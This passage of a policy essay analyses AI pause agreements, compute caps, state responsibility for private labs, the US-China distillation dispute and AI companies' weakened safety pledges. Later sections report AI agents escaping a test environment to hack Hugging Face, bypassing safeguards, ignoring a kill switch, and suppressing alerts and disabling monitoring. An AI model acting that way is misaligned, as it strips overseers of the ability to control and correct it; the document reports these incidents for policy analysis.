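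A purpose test would spare more harmless AI projects, but it would guard poorly against the danger. A waterworks does not turn its chlorine into a weapon by mistake, but Scher and colleagues fear that a developer could create superintelligence by accident, even with good intentions. A general-purpose model also has no single purpose to test, since the same system might translate documents one day and help design its successor the next. The convention's approach is more attractive to someone worried mainly about deliberate misuse.

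The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) protects peaceful work more strongly. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In return, they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. MIRI's draft is modelled on this bargain, and members could keep using AI chips under supervision.

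The NPT's weakness is that it lets peaceful work bring a country close to a weapon. The treaty does not limit how far a country may enrich uranium, although the same machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. In 2005 the agency's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its inspection agreement because it had hidden nuclear material and activities. The same enrichment could have been lawful if Iran had declared everything. On the third view, openly moving closer to a bomb could still be defection if it left rivals too little time to respond. MIRI's draft caps the work itself to try to prevent members from moving closer to superintelligence, even openly.

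Nuclear inspectors also have a physical reference point that AI inspectors lack. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed to make a bomb. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation would produce dangerous AI. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a cautious guess, so a country that exceeds it can more easily argue that it did nothing dangerous.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more general explanation of why some technologies are harder to control. If military and civilian uses look alike, a country needs intrusive inspections to tell whether its rival is cheating. If the technology is also embedded throughout the rival's armed forces and economy, those inspections expose other secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when both are true, because governments are least willing to allow the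 inspections that would make a treaty trustworthy.

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, and they may belong to a bank, a hospital or an intelligence agency. MIRI's draft agreement includes measures to make these uses easier to distinguish. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so the technical body could require slow connections in clusters that only serve customers. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. These measures would help much less with research. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a new kind of AI might involve only a few people with ordinary computers, which would look much like any other software project.

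### Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 10²⁴ FLOP run two years into an agreement could produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. After a little over four years, a run of the same size could produce one that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, even if every member had obeyed the cap throughout.

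The limit on clusters would have to fall just as quickly to provide the same protection. A limit of 16 H100s today would have to drop to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a third of one after three and a half years. By MIRI's comparison, a third of an H100 is within reach of a home computer. Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor home computers, and doubt that they could.

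Progress may also come in jumps or be faster than this average. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to the same estimate. In December 2025 a MIRI blog post suggested that "catch-up" progress, which lets developers match existing capabilities with less computation, might be as fast as 60-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take less than 14 months instead of more than four years.

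Miotti's treaty would deal with this by requiring members to review the cap at least once a year. MIRI's draft allows faster changes, but the United States or China could veto a permanent reduction. If they disagreed, the old limit would stay in force and become looser in practice each year. If either country expected to benefit from that, it could block a lower limit without breaching the agreement.

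The ban on algorithm research is meant to slow this process, and the list of approved techniques helps enforce it. If a developer used a secret new method in a monitored run, that would breach the agreement and also be evidence of forbidden research. But runs below 10²² FLOP aren't checked this way, and they would matter more as algorithms improved. The cap therefore stays effective only as long as the research ban does, and the ban is harder to enforce.

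### Low limits catch harmless work

A cap low enough to allow for better algorithms will also restrict work that poses no danger today. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. If the laboratory added a seventeenth chip, it would have to place the cluster in a declared facility, and a training run of a few weeks could need approval from two governments. Yet Scher and colleagues say models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. Their definition of a large cluster also includes every supercomputer, and they admit their definition of AI, which should not cover programs such as spellcheckers, may be too broad.

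They defend the low limits by arguing that a cap set too high could be disastrous, while one set too low mainly delays useful work. This is persuasive if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. A reader who thinks the danger is remote will give more weight to the medicines and other products the delay would hold back. Raising the 10²⁴ cap tenfold would spare more harmless projects, but with algorithms improving threefold each year, it would also shorten the agreement's useful life by about two years.

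Some breaches of even a well-chosen cap will do no harm. A laboratory's unauthorised run is a breach even if the resulting model is useless, and the laboratory's government may be responsible for failing to prevent it. Members could use the strict rule to decide whether a breach occurred and the first or third view to decide how severely to respond.

### Small clusters that work together

The definition of a cluster is harder to apply when a developer connects many small groups of chips, each below the limit. Such a network counts as one large cluster wherever its parts are, because the definition includes chips that work together on a task. But it is difficult to establish that the groups are working together, since each may look lawful on its own. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a revision of the definition in April 2026 to address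 this.

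## Whether state funding, domestic rules and private companies' projects can be defection

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

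Roussel and colleagues, who discuss this argument, place Wu's announcement shortly after the Statement, but it came before the Statement. Alibaba (2025) announced the spending in February as a three-year programme for cloud computing and AI. Wu presented the roadmap in September, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025). Semafor's *Alibaba shares soar on AI spending boost* (2025) reports that the company also raised its spending target that month.

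Alibaba was therefore not defying the petition, and neither the company nor the Chinese government had accepted a limit that the investment could break. The investment does support AEI's narrower point that an American ban adopted alone would leave at least one well-funded competitor working towards superintelligence. But it is weak evidence about whether China would keep an agreement, because with none in force Alibaba had commercial reasons to invest however trustworthy its government was.

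A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States. *Alibaba's chair issues 'bubble' warning about U.S. AI investments* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the chair, Joe Tsai, was "astounded" by American spending on data centres. Tsai cited Stargate, a $500 billion project by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee that Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba's original plan averages about $18 billion a year.

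On the third view, the pace and secrecy of the investment matter as well as its size. Rivals had plenty of time to respond, because Alibaba announced its plan publicly and spread it over three years, and Chan puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones.

The Chinese state may still have influenced the decision. Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (2025) notes that the pledge came a week after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma met President Xi. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Xi told Alibaba to invest.

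### When a company acts for its state

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Courts treat many of its articles as customary law, though they are not a treaty. Under them, a state commits a wrongful act if the conduct is the state's own and breaches an obligation in force for it. When a company does the training, the four-question test for the second view therefore needs an extra step to establish whether the company's conduct counts as the state's own.

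A company does not act for a state merely because it is registered there. The International Law Commission explains that this limits a state's responsibility and respects the independence of private actors. Private conduct and official conduct both have to pass through one of several routes before they count as the state's. Four matter most for AI:

- **State organs:** ministries, armed forces, courts and local governments all act for the state. A training run by a defence ministry or a provincial government would count.
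- **Delegated authority:** a private body acts for the state when it uses governmental powers that the law has given it. A private inspection firm that licenses training runs would count while issuing licences, but not while training its own model.
- **Instruction, direction or control:** a company acts for the state if it carries out a particular run on government orders or under government control.
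- **Later adoption:** a state can make private conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran had done this by endorsing the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran and deciding to continue it.

State funding alone doesn't establish state control. In the 1980s the United States armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did, despite its "heavy subsidies". For a group's conduct to count as the state's, the International Law Commission explains, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later held that the degree of control required can vary, according to the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*. A government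 that ran a private laboratory from day to day might therefore be responsible for a forbidden training run it hadn't ordered.

If scientists at a defence ministry exceed a cap against orders, their run still counts as the state's, because the articles cover officials who exceed their authority. But a private company that ignores a government's instructions is usually acting for itself.

### Duties to prevent private violations

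A state can also defect through inaction. If it has promised to prevent forbidden training and fails to make a proper effort, that failure is a breach even though the training run is not the state's own act. A commission of jurists drew this distinction in the Tellini case of 1923, after gunmen in Greece killed members of an international team marking the Albanian border. The commission concluded that Greece would be responsible only if it had neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to catch and punish the killers.

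Negotiators can make the duty stricter. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise the companies' activities. The Soviet Union had wanted to keep private companies out of space and the United States had wanted to let them in, so they compromised by making governments answer for their companies.

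The Chemical Weapons Convention requires less of governments. Each member must pass criminal laws that prohibit people and companies on its territory, and its citizens abroad, from doing what the convention forbids states to do. In 1995, before the convention took effect, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The same attack today would not by itself put Japan in breach if Japan had passed and enforced the required laws.

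The space rule suits large training runs better than it suits AI research. Governments can license the few companies able to carry out such runs and monitor their data centres, much as they license rocket launches. Research on algorithms is much harder to observe, so holding a government responsible for every forbidden experiment would put it in breach for many private acts it could not detect. An agreement could use the space rule for large training runs and the chemical rule for research.

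### A company that exceeds the cap

Suppose two countries agree to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and each writes the cap into its own law. A private company in one of them then does a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether its government has breached the agreement depends on what the government did and what it had agreed to do.

| What the government did | Agreement covers only the state's own acts | Government must pass and enforce a ban | Government answers for all private training |
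|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the run | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Knew and let it continue | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Didn't know, because it failed to inspect | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Forbade it and inspected properly, but the company deceived it | No breach | No breach | Breach |

Under the left-hand column, a government could obey the cap itself, say nothing to its companies and benefit from whatever they built. The right-hand column closes that loophole, but it also makes a government a defector when a company has deceived it. That would be a harsh reason to end a pause, so an agreement could give a government a chance to correct the breach if it reports the run promptly.

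The government's handling of the model afterwards also matters. A government that deletes the model and prosecutes the company has enforced the cap, but one that fines the company and gives the model to its armed forces has arguably adopted the violation as its own. On the third view, it has gained the same advantage as if it had ordered the run.

If the cap exists only in national law, the company has broken its own country's rules, but no other country can complain of a breach. A government also can't excuse breaching a treaty by pointing out that its own law allowed the run.

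### Grants, clusters, export controls and safety standards

A government's own policies are acts of the state without any test of attribution, because ministries and legislatures are organs of the state. On the second view, none of the policies below is defection unless an agreement restricts it. The table gives the conditions under which each would count as defection.

| Policy | First view: private gain at the group's expense | Second view: breach of an agreement | Third view: a shift in power |
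|---|---|---|---|
| Public research grants | If the added danger outweighs the benefits | If the agreement bans funding that research | Rarely, unless they pay for a sudden or secret advance |
| State-built cluster | If its use speeds up a dangerous race | If it is undeclared or used for forbidden training | If it makes a breakout too fast to answer |
| Export controls | If the target loses more than the others gain | If the agreement promises access to chips | If they secure a lead that the target cannot recover |
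| Stricter safety standards | No, unless they mainly shut out foreign rivals | Only if the agreement requires common rules | No |
| Deliberately weak standards | If the state gains and the others lose more | If the agreement sets a minimum | If they allow a decisive advance |

An agreement can also change the answers on the first and third views. A grant for larger models is part of the baseline when both countries are racing but departs from it once both have paused. A cluster also becomes more threatening when a rival has paused. In Gan's model, if a follower built enough research computing power to match a paused leader's, that alone would leave the leader with too little time.

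Grants are often weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites a study in which China's total research spending overtook America's, at $1.03 trillion against $1.01 trillion, but those totals cover every field. It also cites an $8.2 billion Chinese fund for machine-learning startups, which is more relevant, though such a fund can also support ordinary products. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's national programmes as efforts to bring AI into areas such as manufacturing, health care and education. The same AI budget may fund both a hospital system and a larger general-purpose model.

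Export controls can help or harm a pause. Chan says that American controls limit the computing power of Chinese laboratories. In Gan's model, this limit would give an American leader that had paused more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, and so make monitoring cheaper. The controls would also leave China less able to respond to an American breakout. If the Chinese government saw them as a way to make its disadvantage permanent, it might refuse to pause at all.

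A country that tightens its own rules while others race is doing the opposite of defecting. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objected that the ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks. In the running example, a country that stops while its rival races ends up worse off, as ITIF would expect, but the two countries' combined payoff rises.

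### Whether lax regulation is itself defection

The argument for calling lax regulation defection is that it can have the same effect as a secret training run. Precautions take time, so a government that lets its companies skip them helps those companies win, while everyone shares the added danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing means that a country chooses a lower level of safety.

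Their formulas also imply that a small reduction in safety can be more tempting than a large one. Take two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, where losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. If both take full precautions, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe to go faster, its payoff rises to 0.53 and its rival's falls to 0.32. If it accepts a 15% risk, its payoff falls to 0.45. Only accepting the 5% risk is defection under Turner's definition. Governments may therefore be more likely to weaken standards a little than to abandon them, and a small change is harder for a rival to notice.

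An American dispute shows how the race can become an argument against regulation. In 2025 a budget bill in the House of Representatives included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Washington Post's *A Dangerous Plan to ‘Win’ the AI Race is Circulating* criticised the ban as extraordinarily broad and warned that it would endanger the public. Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, notes that 17 Republican governors opposed the ban and a nearly unanimous vote defeated it, but its supporters soon tried again. The ban is an imperfect example of a deliberately weak standard, because Congress could have replaced the state rules with national ones. If it had not, companies would have had fewer rules to follow.

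The argument against treating weaker domestic rules as defection is that states may set their own rules unless they have agreed otherwise. Countries differ in how much risk they accept and how badly they need economic growth, and no authority has set the proper level of AI safety. If every country with weaker rules than its neighbour were defecting, the strictest government could set the world's baseline by passing a law at home.

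This reply is persuasive for most regulation, but sovereignty has limits when harm crosses a border. From the 1920s, fumes from a private smelter in Trail, Canada, damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Someone who holds the second view could accept a similar duty for AI without an AI treaty.

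The Trail ruling is hard to apply to AI because American farmers could point to damaged crops as evidence, while a government accused of lax AI rules has usually caused no comparable harm yet. The ruling would be easier to apply after a serious accident, but someone worried about extinction cannot wait for one. An agreed minimum standard would avoid this problem, because failing to enforce it would be a breach even if nothing had gone wrong.

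### The dispute over copied models

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies opened fraudulent accounts, sent requests through intermediaries that concealed their origin, and used prompts designed to extract the models' hidden reasoning.

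The agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). China rejected the accusation, and its commerce ministry called the campaign against distillation a pretext for "industrial monopoly" (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*). The ministry also described distillation as a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in Chinese state media). In July it had accused American companies of distilling Chinese models (Prothom Alo, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

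Both governments accept that distillation can be legitimate. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the American advisory itself calls it a useful research technique. The dispute is partly about access under the American companies' terms of use, which are contracts and not an agreement between states. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reports that the Chinese companies allegedly violated those terms.

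On the second view, then, China has not necessarily defected even if every allegation is true. Being aware of private conduct falls short of instructing or controlling it, and the International Law Commission says that a state answers for private conduct it did not instruct or control only if it has given a specific undertaking. The closest candidate is the 2015 commitment by Xi and President Barack Obama that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. But that was a political promise, and knowing about distillation is not the same as supporting it. It is also debatable whether distillation counts as theft of intellectual property.

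The first view gives the United States a better case. An article in Just Security, an American legal and policy journal, argues that Chinese laboratories extract capabilities without bearing the computing, engineering and safety costs of creating them. The laboratories gain at their American competitors' expense, though cheaper models also benefit customers around the world. Whether the group as a whole loses depends partly on how copying affects the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller gap between known competitors makes the leader take more risks, so copying that keeps followers close could add to the danger.

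American officials disagree about how far copying could shift power. The September statement warned that copying improves Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. If he is right, copying cannot produce a breakout on its own. It could still shorten the response window, because a company that starts close behind a paused leader can overtake it sooner.

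### A race at two levels

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese firms of copying before the White House took up the accusation in April. By September, this complaint about competitors' use of commercial products had become a dispute between governments.

This happens easily because the AI race has two levels. Companies say they can't slow down while their competitors continue, and governments say they can't restrain their companies while a foreign rival continues. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to senators about the contest with China in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), while his company was also competing with other American laboratories. A company can sincerely believe in the foreign threat and still benefit when politicians treat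 domestic limits as helping the foreign rival.

National law can deal with the first excuse by binding every company in the country at once. Dealing with the second requires an agreement between governments, which may not suit the politicians who have to sign it. Roussel and colleagues point out that national leaders are also playing a domestic game, in which the next election can matter more than the country's long-term interest.

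Governments can also treat parts of the contest separately. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the United States should out-compete China commercially and militarily but remain open to a narrow, verified deal on superintelligence. Such a deal would cover only work towards superintelligence, so Alibaba could keep selling cloud services and training ordinary models.

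The two levels also make restraint harder to demonstrate than a violation. A country has paused only if all its laboratories have, so one laboratory's secret run can make the whole country look like a defector. If a country has five laboratories and each independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 77%. At 85% each, it is 44%, which is about how confident a government must be for pausing to be its better choice in the stag-hunt version of Gan's game. Real laboratories are not independent, because they respond to the same laws and inspectors. A government that enforces a cap well can therefore raise all five chances together, but one laboratory's promise to hold back does little to reassure a foreign rival about the other four.

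## Broken, weakened and suspended pledges by AI companies

AI companies have made many public promises about safety, most of which no court would enforce. The second view can still cover these promises, because a company that publishes one has accepted a rule. The four-question test for treaties then applies with little change, with the company in place of the state. It is harder to apply, though, because the company has usually written the rule itself, judges its own compliance and can change the wording.

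### The 2023 letter calling for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

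More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the first 1,100 signatories, along with the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture.

The letter did not lead to a pause. Its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Google kept training Gemini, which it said that December outperformed GPT-4 on most tests. Some signatories also continued to develop AI. Stability AI released a language model in April, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, which released its first model, Grok, in November.

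This is a weak case of defection on the second view, though it looks hypocritical. The signatories had asked for a joint pause, which never began, and had not promised to stop alone. Stability AI's model and the first Grok were also weaker than GPT-4, so even a binding version of the letter would have allowed training them. OpenAI had promised nothing either. The letter quoted OpenAI's earlier remark that "at some point" leading developers might need to agree to limit the growth of computation, and added, "That point is now." But OpenAI had not said when that point would come.

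On the first view, labs that were already racing did not defect by carrying on, but starting a new lab is different because it adds a competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team to a race between two bitter enemies raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67% if no team knows the others' capabilities. On this view, it is therefore easier to criticise Musk for founding xAI than Google for continuing with Gemini, although another competitor may also benefit customers.

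### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a set of promises that sixteen companies had accepted, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds above which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company decides when this promise to pause applies.

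The governments already had reason to doubt such promises. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four leading developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given it that access. The British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

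In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March but did not publish details of its safety tests until weeks later. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined the model.

The parliamentarians had a reasonable grievance, since people were using the model before they could read how Google had tested it. However, it is doubtful that this was a breach. The companies had promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but the text set no deadline for publishing test results. If the text had required publication on the day of release, anyone could have settled the dispute by comparing the release date with the publication date.

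### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a clearer promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It recommends stricter measures for the industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

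What Anthropic still promises about delay depends on its competitors:

| Anthropic's evidence | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model like its own | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
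| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, available at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

This resembles the strategy of complying only while others do, but Anthropic wants strong evidence about every relevant competitor before it will hold back. In the stag-hunt version of Gan's game, 44% confidence in the rival is enough. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since companies keep much of their safety work secret, the promise to match careful competitors may seldom take effect.

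#### How Anthropic explained the change

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. With biological weapons, for example, models passed the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. Governments had also moved slowly, which Anthropic blamed partly on a political climate hostile to regulation.

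Anthropic's other reason was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards it had planned for more powerful models. It cites a RAND report's finding that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. An executive made the commercial argument more bluntly, telling Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor).

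#### Whether it was defection

On the second view, Anthropic withdrew from its promise openly. It published the new policy on the day it took effect, and it had always presented the RSP as a document that would change. It broke no promise in the RSP unless it had already trained or released a model without the safeguards the old policy required.

Anthropic gave no real notice, however. The treaty rules described earlier often give other parties months to prepare, but the new RSP lets Anthropic publish a change on the day it takes effect. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. It also dropped the promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice, since by its own account a situation in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead "has not yet arisen". Changing the policy beforehand is more honest than breaking it later, but a promise to pause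 is of little use to others if the company can drop it as soon as pausing looks likely to set it back.

Other people had reason to rely on Anthropic's pause promise. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also says the principles behind these frameworks informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anyone who chose to work at Anthropic because of the promise relied on it more directly.

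The Seoul commitments make the verdict less clear. Anthropic had promised in Seoul not to develop a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with saying that it cannot follow its own recommendations alone. It could reply that the recommendations are for the industry and that the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds. Anthropic may have avoided a breach only because the Seoul promise was so loose.

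The first view depends on whether a lone pause makes the world safer, which is disputed. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In Gan's model, a lone pause halves the chance of catastrophe. A developer that abandons such a pause while its rival advances therefore lowers the combined payoff and defects under Turner's definition, as does a victim that restarts its programme. If Anthropic is right about the danger, abandoning the pause may raise the combined payoff, in which case it is not defection.

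Anthropic benefits commercially if people accept its argument, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the argument wrong. Its evidence that it influenced other companies gives the change mixed support, because those companies copied a policy that still included the promise to pause.

### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

A few months after Anthropic dropped its promise, Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily stopped some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

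OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on models it was preparing to deploy. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

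OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training of its most capable models. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that an agent had bypassed several safeguards and failed to respond to a "kill switch". OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

On the second view, a company that ends such a pause does not defect if it has met the conditions it announced. OpenAI would break its word by resuming before it was confident in the new safeguards, but this would be hard to prove because outsiders can't easily check how confident a company is. A condition such as approval by a named outside evaluator would be much easier to check.

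With Gan's payoffs, the first view has the strange result that OpenAI would defect by resuming training while a competitor continued, even if OpenAI had kept every condition. The competitor that never paused would not be defecting, so a company worried about such accusations would do better never to pause. Resuming would not be defection, however, if the new safeguards made the training safe enough to keep the combined payoff from falling.

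These pauses still show that a developer will sometimes stop profitable work without a treaty or a promise from its competitors. But both companies stopped after incidents involving their own systems, when continuing could also have damaged the companies themselves. The pauses are weaker evidence that either company would stop for months because of a danger mostly to others.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

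In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of frontier AI in three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, companies and governments would coordinate the pace, and eventually countries including China would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, as the Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

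A promise to admit evaluators is easier to keep while others race than a promise to slow down, because it barely reduces a company's lead. To judge whether the two companies have kept this promise, people would need to know who the evaluators are, which models they can examine, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. If a company chooses its own evaluator and binds it to secrecy, it might satisfy the wording of the pledge without reassuring anyone.

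Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, welcomes evaluators but points out that they solve the problem inside a laboratory, not between rival countries. She proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs and on which work must slow or stop when those signs appear. Her examples include a rapid rise in AI research done by AI and sharper attempts to manipulate tests. Such an agreement would give a pledge a definite trigger, but Anthropic's experience with the RSP counts against the idea because Anthropic also set triggers in advance and then could not tell whether its models had reached them.

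Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace and said that if AI experiments are unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". But he signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, along with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the accord is a self-described "joint commitment" that will "voluntarily" hold the companies to "robust internal controls".

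A company could satisfy that wording while training larger models as fast as it can. "Robust" is vague enough that companies could honestly disagree about whether they had complied. In early October, soon after the signing, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That suggests its controls were not yet robust, though a company trying to keep the promise would also report such a weakness.

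According to Tom's Hardware, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight. If the court agreed, OpenAI would need that oversight to continue the work, whether or not it kept Altman's pledge.

### When a company's own policy becomes law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes some voluntary policies binding. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They may not make misleading statements about their compliance. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

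Like the second view, the law therefore treats a company that changes its policy openly very differently from one that keeps the old text and ignores it. A dispute over SB 53 arose within weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

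The model was the first that OpenAI had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI denied any violation. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in a safety report published with the model. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in tests.

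Nobody disputes that SB 53 was in force and applied to OpenAI, so the case depends on what the framework covered. If the Midas Project has read the framework correctly, high cyber risk alone required the safeguards, and the model's autonomy is irrelevant. OpenAI's defense holds only if the framework also made long-range autonomy a condition and the model lacked it. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for such autonomy and relies on indirect measures. The Midas Project adds that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

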